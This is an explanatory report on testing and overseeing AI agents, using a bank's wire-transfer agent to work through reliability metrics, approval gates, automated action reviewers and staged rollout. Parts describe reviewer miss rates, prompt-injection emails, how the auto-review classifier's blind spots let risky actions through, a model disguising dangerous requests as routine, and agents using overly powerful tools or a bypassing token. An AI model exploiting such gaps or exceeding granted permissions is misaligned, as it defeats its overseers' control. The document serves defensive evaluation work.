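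An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails at the same jobs or fails at random. Suppose agent A always succeeds at 90 out of 100 jobs and always fails at the other ten, while agent B has a 90% chance of succeeding at each job. Both average 90%.

| Measure, with eight attempts at each job | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
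| pass@8 | 90% | Almost 100% |

Agent A is easier to deploy because the bank can send the ten difficult jobs to employees. With Agent B, nobody knows beforehand which customer will get the wrong answer.

The measure comes from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which agents talk to customers and change bookings or issue refunds. Sierra, which created it, lists consistency across millions of interactions among the requirements for a real agent. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), τ-bench showed that agents with 60% success on a single attempt may be consistent over several attempts in only 25% of cases. However, the original τ-bench figures, including a pass^8 below 25% on retail tasks, describe older models from mid-2024, according to the software vendor Future AGI.

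A strict measure can still count correct runs as failures. An agent may check a customer's balance before or after reading the fee policy and reach the same correct refund. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore accepts tool calls in any valid order unless the rules require a particular one, such as verifying the customer's identity before opening a record.

### Consistency and robustness

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate reliability from average success in more detail, using twelve metrics that cover consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. They tested 15 models on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

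They ran each task five times. Outcome consistency for a task is

C = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent is consistently wrong, so a reader needs the success rate as well. The researchers average C over all tasks.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each request in five ways, changed the format of tool responses, and made tools fail with 20% probability. They report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

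The next table compares two OpenAI models on the airline tasks, using Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to reworded requests | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to changed tool formats | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 1.000 | 1.000 |
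| Share without a rule violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Average success rose by 19 percentage points, but consistency barely changed. The small fall in rule-following means little with only 26 tasks. GPT-5.5 was also less consistent on GAIA, the more open-ended benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model gives an overall consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks.

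The most common violation across all the models was an incorrect charge or refund, which is a bad sign for the bank agent. A 6.4% violation rate is also well above the 1% the bank could tolerate for refunds. The comparison is loose because the airline violations include minor ones and were identified by another language model, GPT-4o.

The perfect score for tool failures means that faults did not lower the model's success rate, but the model may still have responded to them unsafely. An agent could switch to an unnecessarily powerful tool after a failure, as models did in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and still complete the task and get a perfect score for robustness.

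Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports average success from 16.7% to 80.0% for the 15 agents, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the scoring method also narrows the reliability range, because one third of the overall score is robustness, on which even the weakest agents scored at least 0.84. The team had also not yet tested the newest models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

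Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately because two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. They agree that an agent that never fails is consistent by definition, but point out that current agents are far from that.

These benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but they are too small to justify letting an agent send wire transfers. Even if a model passed all 130 airline runs, the zero-failure rule would show only that its failure rate was below about 2.3%, assuming the runs were independent.

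### Correlated runs

The rule counts every run as new evidence. If the bank writes 30 refund scenarios and runs each ten times, it has 300 runs but only 30 different situations. An agent that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again, so repeat runs add less information than the first.

Survey statisticians use a simple correction for this problem:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

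Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (identical results).

| Correlation | Effective sample | Failure rate that 300 clean runs rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | About 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | About 5% |
| 1 | 30 | About 10% |

The correction is only a rough guide here, because the bank can't measure the correlation if every run succeeds. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that an assessor who suspects correlation may need an infeasible amount of testing to gain confidence. More clean runs help only if other evidence rules out the pessimistic explanations for them. A few failures can sometimes make the assessor more confident, presumably because they show that the runs don't all repeat the same result. For the bank, 300 different refund scenarios are much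 better evidence of a low failure rate than 30 scenarios repeated ten times, although the bank still needs some repeats to measure consistency.

Failures can also come in groups once the agent is in use. If the agent misreads one foreign bank's account format, every wire to that bank may go wrong on the same day. The loss that day could be many times the average, even if the average loss over several years stays within the budget.

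A second agent that checks the first also helps less if their mistakes are correlated. If each misses 1% of bad wires and their mistakes are independent, only 0.01% get past both. If they run on the same model and the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 0.5% get past both, 50 times as many. Conventional software has the same weakness. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argue that engineers can't simply assume that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

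### Unrepresentative tests and changing agents

The test cases also have to resemble the agent's real work. Suppose 2% of the bank's wires go abroad and the 12,000 tests include only domestic ones. The agent could pass every test and still send all the foreign wires to the wrong account. Its overall failure rate would then be 2%, 80 times what the bank can tolerate.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of real use. The bank can draw cases at random from past requests, but the sample will include few rare ones, such as foreign wires. It should therefore test foreign wires separately and weight those results by how often such wires occur.

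Tests that concentrate on difficult cases still find a fault in the fewest runs. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook on software that does many things at once, gives an example in which a fault causes 1% of ordinary tests to fail. A targeted test that raises the failure rate to 30% cuts the runs needed to catch the fault with 99% confidence from 458 to 13. The bank can't treat the 30% as the failure rate in normal use, so it needs both kinds of test.

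The tests may contain mistakes. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On GAIA, the Princeton team found that agents could find the correct answers in a file in the test environment or in copies on the web. A test with faults like these can't establish a failure rate of 0.025%, or one in 4,000, because the faults affect a far larger share of the results.

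The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same. If the bank replaces the model every six months, it has to repeat much of the testing each time.

### Why an average doesn't describe an attacker

Unlike most customers, attackers look for the one request that the agent will mishandle. Suppose the agent resists 99.9% of emails with hidden instructions. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 3,000 different emails has about a 95% chance that at least one will work. The same arithmetic underlies the zero-failure rule, by which the bank needs about 3,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

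A real attacker may need fewer attempts, because each response can help the attacker improve the next one. Once an email works, the attacker can send it again and aim for the largest wire the agent can release. So the bank should record how many attempts skilled testers needed and how much they could have stolen. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their metrics, so a high reliability score doesn't show that an agent can resist them.

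Reports of zero failures can be hard to interpret too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A bank can't put these counts into the zero-failure formula as if they were independent runs. If a developer doesn't give the number of trials or explain how it rounded the result, a reported 0% may not even mean that there were no failures.

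### Failure rates that testing can't establish

In a 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing bugs during testing and predicting the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding just the last one would take about 340,000 years.

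Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, shows where the limit is. It has four safety integrity levels, with separate targets for functions that operate only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, and for those that operate frequently or continuously. The table applies the zero-failure rule to the highest failure rate each level allows.

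| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean tests needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 29 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 299 | Below 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

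(Rabanser and colleagues give 1 in 100,000 as the limit for level 4, but that is the lower end of its range.)

The tolerable rate for wires, 1 in 4,000, falls within the per-demand range for level 3, which shows that the bank's target is demanding but possible to test. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and build the system, so 12,000 clean runs alone don't mean that an agent meets it.

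Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can establish very low failure rates for a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly. The bank agent partly fits this description, since it sends only 200 wires a month and a simulator can run thousands in a day. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case. The bank can reasonably test for a failure rate of 1 in 4,000. If a single failure could cost $20 million, the same budget would require 12 million runs, and small errors in the simulator or the checking would matter more than the number of runs.

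### Ways to need fewer runs

Reducing the harm from one failure is often the cheapest solution. If the payment system lets the agent release wires of no more than $500 and sends larger ones to an employee, 200 small wires a month need only about 300 tests instead of 12,000. A limit on the monthly total protects the bank even if failures come in groups or an attacker finds a way to cause them. A $1,000 limit would keep losses within the budget however often the agent failed, but it would allow only two $500 wires a month.

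The bank then depends on the limit, so it has to test whether the limit works. Because ordinary software usually gives the same result for the same input, a few well-chosen tests can reveal more than thousands of random ones. Testers might try $500.00 and $500.01, send two requests at the same moment, or use another currency.

Hsu and colleagues take a similar approach to the ceiling a shared platform sets for its agents. A single counterexample would disprove the claim that no agent can exceed that ceiling, so they rely on the design of the platform's controls and use adversarial tests to look for a way past them. The claim covers only containment, so an agent could stay within every limit and still send $500 to the wrong customer.

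For a small permission layer, the bank can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. Engineers could prove that no sequence of requests makes the layer approve more than the daily limit, including sequences that no tester would think of. A similar proof isn't practical for the language model, because nobody can state precisely what counts as a correct response to every possible customer. The proof covers only requests that pass through the layer, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS if the agent had still found a token that bypassed the layer.

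Human approval can reduce the failures that reach customers. If employees catch 90% of bad wires in tests, the bank can accept a failure rate ten times higher from the agent itself, so it needs about 1,200 runs instead of 12,000.

Real use also provides evidence, and a limited release lets the bank collect it while the possible losses are small. The agent writes 60 case notes within a few hours but needs five years to send 12,000 wires. Live cases are more realistic than simulated ones, but the bank doesn't know the correct answer beforehand and may not learn of a misdirected wire until a customer complains weeks later. It should therefore wait that long before counting a wire as a success.

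## Human approval of individual actions

The number of the agent's mistakes that human approval can catch depends on how the approval step is designed and how carefully people use it.

### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is a point at which a named person or a separate check must agree before an action goes ahead. For the bank agent's wire transfers, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes a wire by sending the payment tool a payee, an account number and an amount.
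2. Software outside the model holds the request, and nothing the model writes can release it.
3. An employee sees the exact account and amount, what approval will do, and whether the bank could get the money back.
4. The employee approves, edits or rejects the request. Approval covers this wire only and lapses if any detail changes.
5. The payment system sends the wire, and the log records who decided and how long they took.

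In Anthropic's Claude Code, the program enforces the permission rules, regardless of the instructions in the model's prompt. An instruction such as "ask before sending a wire" cannot by itself block the transfer until a person approves it.

Many gates fail at the third step because the person can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. A prompt might show the command that runs a setup script but not the code in the script, which the person is also approving. A bank employee would have the same problem with a screen that showed only "Run payment batch 7?"

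*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes four principles for a better approval screen. The screen should restate what the user wanted, tie the review to the exact action, show the combined consequence of the agent's steps, and contain claims the reviewer can check. Emailing a file looks harmless unless the reviewer can see that the agent has just copied another customer's records into it. If the agent claims the customer confirmed the payee by phone, the reviewer needs a link to the call record. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

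A human approval can be limited to a single action. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a user who disagrees with an automated denial can approve that exact action for one retry, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Similar actions later in the session still need their own review.

### What one approval can cover

Approving every action is expensive. With the volumes used earlier, the bank agent writes 20,000 case notes, makes 2,000 refunds and sends 200 wires a month. At one minute each, approving all of them would take 370 hours, which is more than two full-time jobs. Approving only the wires would take a little over three hours. The bank can also have employees approve several actions at once:

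| Approval covers | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A single wire | The employee sees the final details | Prompts increase with volume |
| A plan | Refund two fees, then email the customer | The employee can judge the whole approach | Details may change along the way |
| A batch | 40 refunds at the end of the day | Patterns stand out, such as ten refunds to one account | One bad refund can hide among 39 good ones |
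| Actions above a limit | Wires over $500 | Attention goes to the largest losses | The agent can split a payment, and small mistakes add up |

People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. The comparison is imperfect because a plan contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one for reasons unrelated to safety.

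Plan approval can also reduce later supervision. In Claude Code, the user can approve a plan and then review each edit, or approve it and let the agent continue with automated checks. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and again when it proposes the finished code change, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A bank could likewise require approval of both the plan and the final wire, because a plan to "pay the supplier" doesn't specify which account the money goes to.

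As with the refund cap, a limit on each wire transfer needs to be combined with a limit on the total. The control catalogue by Hsu and colleagues includes caps on the value, number and speed of transactions.

### Allowed, ask-first and blocked

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to sort actions. Software first blocks anything that matches a deny rule, then permits anything that matches an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. The rules depend on how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do.

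Claude Code works in a similar way. Anthropic's developer documentation has the program check deny rules before it considers the current permission mode or any allow rules, so a broad allow rule can't override a specific prohibition. The main modes, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes them, are:

| Mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Manual | The agent asks before most file edits, commands and network access |
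| Accept edits | The agent can edit, move and delete files in its working folder without asking |
| Plan | The agent explores and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the source files until the user approves |
| Auto | A second model reviews actions in place of the user |
| Bypass permissions | The agent does nearly everything without asking, although deny rules still apply |

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. A user who installs the current version and keeps the default settings therefore gets automated review of most actions that would once have triggered an approval prompt.

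Codex has separate settings for what the agent can do and when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the usual local setup, in which a sandbox lets the agent read files, make edits and run commands in its working folder, with no network access. The agent must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. The user can turn off these prompts without removing the sandbox's limits.

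For connected apps, Codex always requires approval if a tool's label describes the call as destructive, so this rule is only as reliable as the label.

Codex's browser tool needs approval before it visits a new website. Codex can also operate other programs on the user's computer, and OpenAI sends the approval request for each app to the user even if automated review handles other requests. But approving a website or an app allows many different actions. On a single banking site, an agent could check a balance or empty the account, so the bank would still need a separate approval step for payments.

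### Automated review in place of prompts

Both companies now offer a second model that approves or denies actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. Other actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier that decides quickly and reasons at length only if its first check raises a concern.

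The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision and keeps it from seeing instructions planted in tool results. Codex's reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, which give it more context but could also mislead it.

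The companies report these error rates:

| Reviewer | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Missed 9.7% |
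| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | Missed 0.7% |

The Codex figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The table can't show which reviewer is better, because each company wrote its own tests. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The bank could face the same problem if a customer wrote "please sort out my payments" and the reviewer took that as consent to a wire transfer.

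Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect on workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, so 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The 99% approval rate doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

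Automated review also misses actions that are never sent to it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act harmfully inside the sandbox or make a dangerous request look routine. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports, second-hand, a stress test in which Claude Code's auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because file edits skipped the classifier.

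### How people use approval prompts

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

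These figures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic interprets them to mean that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Watching and stepping in suits software, where people can usually test and reverse changes, better than wire transfers, where the money may leave before anyone can interrupt.

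Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and later gave 97%. It doesn't state the sample for either figure, so the difference may not mean that people have become less careful. A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would accept 97% of them.

A better test uses requests that the reviewer should reject. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured, and approving the command had no effect. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

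The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The experiment probably understates how careful people are at work, because the testers had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product that did better. Even so, a catch rate this low is strong evidence that people don't read every prompt.

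The same results suggest that a person may add little after an automated check. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

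Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Recent Claude models without the extra safeguards had let through an average of only 0.09%, so this test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helped.

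### Why approval weakens with volume

A reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless requests learns that the next one will probably be harmless too, and may approve it without reading it carefully to save time and let the work continue. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software shouldn't treat it as a sign of trust or a reason to grant more permissions.

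Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing certain commands without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, more than twice as many as uninformative prompts did.

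Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance to allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask each time. Compared with people who were asked about each action, these users saw fewer prompts about actions that went too far, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had personally approved 133. Only 26 of the 140 rules allowed or forbade an action in advance, and the other 114 required the agent to ask.

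### Testing the reviewers

Hsu and colleagues propose judging an approval step by what reviewers do. They would record how long each approval takes, how often reviewers edit or reject a request, and whether the screen shows the affected resource and the consequence. They would also check the quality of a sample of reviews. These records would show when reviewers approve requests so reflexively that the agent is in a higher autonomy tier than its settings suggest.

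The log alone can mislead. Three seconds of review may be enough for a familiar $35 refund but not for a wire to a new payee. A low rejection rate could mean that the reviewers are careless or that the agent is good. Hsu and colleagues don't set thresholds, and they list as an open question which patterns show careful review.

Hsu and colleagues therefore also recommend planting errors. The bank would mix deliberately wrong wire requests in with the real ones on the same screen, and software would block the planted requests even if an employee approved them. A planted request might have two digits of the account number swapped, ten times the correct amount, or a payee the customer never named. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. An employee who feared punishment for missing an error might start rejecting good wires.

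### Calculating what gets through

If e is the share of the agent's actions that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, the share of all actions that go wrong unnoticed is

u = e × (1 − c)

Suppose the bank agent gets 1% of wires wrong and employees catch 45 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 90%, so the estimate is 1% × 10% = 0.1%. But 50 planted errors are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 78% to 97%, which gives a range of about 0.03% to 0.22%:

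| Catch rate | Wires that go wrong unnoticed | At 200 wires a month |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.22% | One every two to three months |
| 90% | 0.10% | One every five months |
| 97% | 0.03% | One every 17 months |

The bank's loss budget allowed one misdirected wire in 4,000, or 0.025%, so even the best case isn't good enough, and the agent itself has to make fewer mistakes. With a catch rate of exactly 90%, the zero-failure formula required about 1,200 clean test runs. With the cautious figure of 78%, it requires about 2,600.

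Planting more errors would narrow the interval, to about 87% to 92% if employees caught 450 of 500. But if reviewers were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, 0.86% of wires would go wrong unnoticed, and the approval step would prevent very few bad wires.

### What planted errors don't show

A planted-error test measures only how well employees catch the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. Employees may spot an amount that is ten times too high but miss a fraudulent invoice with a plausible payee, which is what an attacker would send. The errors they miss could also be the most expensive kind, in which case a 90% catch rate would overstate how much money the approval step protects.

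Planting bad requests frequently can distort the result. If the bank added 50 to one month's 200 wires, a fifth of the requests would be fake. Employees would soon notice and read more carefully than usual. Four a month would be harder to notice, but the bank would need about a year to plant 50, and the agent or the staff might change in the meantime.

The test also has to count the good wires that employees reject, since an employee who rejected every wire would catch all 50 errors. Even a well-run test may not predict how people respond to a rare real emergency, which Hsu and colleagues list as another open question.

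### More approvals or stronger containment

One response to higher risk is to require more approvals. The bank that Hsu and colleagues describe bars its agents from moving funds on their own and requires human approval for every message to a customer. A person can notice things that no fixed rule covers, such as a customer who sounds coached by a fraudster. Anthropic promotes automated review but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

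The alternative is to limit what the agent can do and ask less often. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to fix the sandbox's boundaries first. It says that in its own use of Codex, it sets firm technical boundaries, lets low-risk actions proceed quickly and requires explicit decisions on riskier ones. Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because such rules create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Both companies benefit commercially when their agents interrupt people less, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports their position.

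However, containment can't replace judgement about individual payments, because a payment system can enforce a $500 limit but can't verify whether the customer meant to pay a particular person. The choice between approval and containment is clearest at the extremes. Requiring approval for case notes, which the bank can correct, wastes reviewers' attention. For a large wire to a new payee, the bank should require approval as well as technical limits, because neither is reliable enough alone.

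The bank can use containment to reduce how many of the wires in between need approval. It could let the agent send small wires only to payees the customer has already confirmed, cap the daily total, and delay the first payment to any new account. If 30 of the 200 monthly wires still needed approval, employees would review one or two each working day and could call the customer when something looked odd. The bank could then raise or lower the $500 limit depending on how many planted errors employees catch at that workload.

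## Staged deployment and the widening of permissions

Raising the $500 limit would be one step in a staged deployment, in which an organisation gradually expands an agent's users, volume or permissions and decides after each step whether to continue. Each step exposes the bank to a limited loss, and the bank sees the agent do real work before giving it more.

### From sandbox to wider use

Published schemes use different labels but mostly follow the same order. For the bank's wire transfers, the stages would look like this:

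| Stage | Who sends the wire | What the bank learns | What should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Nobody, since the payment system is a copy | How the agent handles known scenarios | A failed floor, such as obeying a planted instruction |
| Shadow mode | An employee, without using the agent's answer | Whether the agent agrees with employees on live cases | Disagreements that nobody can explain |
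| Drafting for approval | An employee, using the agent's draft | How often employees correct or reject drafts | Frequent corrections, or employees who miss planted errors |
| Canary release | The agent, for a small share of wires | What happens to real payments | A stop condition set beforehand, such as one misdirected wire |
| Wider use | The agent, for most wires | Rare failures and changes over time | Any sign that the earlier evidence no longer applies |

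A sandbox can make an agent look ready when it isn't, because its scenarios contain only problems that someone thought of. Shadow mode also exposes the agent to problems that come up in real work. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in a 90-day introduction plan. It can reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations and corrections that employees had been making without anyone noticing.

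*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) documents a shadow phase for a monitor that checks an agent's output, rather than for an agent itself. On its first run, the monitor wrongly flagged a star rating shared by about ten sources as suspicious repetition. The developers fixed the rule the same day, before the false alarm could recur daily in live use. The monitor then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm, which shows that the fix worked but not that the monitor would catch a real fault.

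Shadow mode can't fully test longer tasks. When the bank agent proposes a question for the customer, nobody answers it, and the case continues along the path the employee chose. Agreement between the agent and the employee can also be misleading, since both may make the same mistake. The agent's credentials should be read-only at this stage so that it can't act.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work that people and agents share, lists evidence for moving an agent out of shadow mode and later out of full review. This evidence includes how often people agree with the agent or overrule it, how often the agent declines to act, and whether results hold across shifts, teams and types of data. CHAP leaves the thresholds to each organisation.

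The approval stage is limited by how carefully employees read the drafts, and many agents operate under similar human oversight. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened and that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Agents have improved since then, so both shares may have fallen.

A canary release, a live trial on part of the traffic, is the first stage at which the agent's mistakes reach customers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop the release. The agent also must not change during the release, or the bank would be watching a different version from the one it tested. According to the paper, a canary release is sufficient for an agent that only summarises,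 but shadow mode or approval may be better for an agent that modifies records.

The bank must also choose which wires go into the canary release. Domestic payments to known payees are the safest choice, but the bank would learn little from them about how the agent handles foreign payments to new payees. A random sample is more informative but riskier.

### What a limited release can reveal

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 actions has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of appearing in 500 actions and a 95% chance in 3,000, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule. The next table shows how long the bank would need if the agent handled 10% of the volumes used earlier.

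| Action | Actions a month | Time to reach 500 | Time to reach 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case notes | 2,000 | About a week | About six weeks |
| Refunds | 200 | Two and a half months | 15 months |
| Wire transfers | 20 | Two years | 12 and a half years |

The bank should therefore end a stage after a set number of actions rather than weeks. A two-week trial would cover about a thousand case notes but only about ten wires.

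A failure may also go unnoticed. If the bank detects half of its agent's mistakes, the chance of detecting a one-in-1,000 failure within 3,000 actions falls from 95% to 78%. Some failures occur only on certain dates, so a release that runs from the 5th to the 25th of the month would miss a fault in month-end payments however many wires it included.

### Users, volume and permissions

The bank can widen the agent's deployment by raising the volume, adding customers or granting new permissions. If only the volume rises, the earlier evidence mostly still applies, although rare failures start to appear and reviewers get busier. New customers bring requests the agent hasn't seen. The earlier evidence covers new permissions least, because they make new kinds of failure possible.

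Changing one of these at a time helps the bank find the cause if failures increase. Singapore's voluntary framework, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), suggests controlling a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. It describes how GovTech, the government's technology agency, introduced coding agents from October 2025. GovTech began with its own employees and low-risk systems, and didn't let the agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested a controlled route to approved tools.

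The second phase was just beginning when the case study appeared. GovTech planned to admit developers from other agencies, then vendors and contractors. GovTech's own developers would get the new tools first, starting with the design program Figma, so the people with the most experience of the agents would be the first to use the new permissions. The case study mentions network problems and the burden on human approvers but gives no failure counts, so readers can't tell from it whether the phasing prevented any harm.

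### Earning permissions by score

An organisation can also set rules in advance for when an agent gains or loses permissions. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published by Amazon Web Services in August 2026, describes a design in which each agent has a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests.

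| Tier | Score range | Score needed for promotion | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | None | Read and list |
| T2 | 41–70 | 46 | Also write, with human approval of high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4 | 91–100 | 96 | Full access, with audits afterwards |

Promotion requires a score five points above the bottom of the new tier, held for a whole window of 50 actions. Suppose the bank agent is in T3 and its score rises to 93, which is within T4's range. The agent stays in T3 until it reaches 96 and holds that score. If it then slips back to 93, it keeps full access, and it loses T4 only below 91. To return, it needs 96 again. Without the five-point gap, an agent hovering around 91 would keep gaining and losing access. With it, two agents that both score 93 can have very different permissions.

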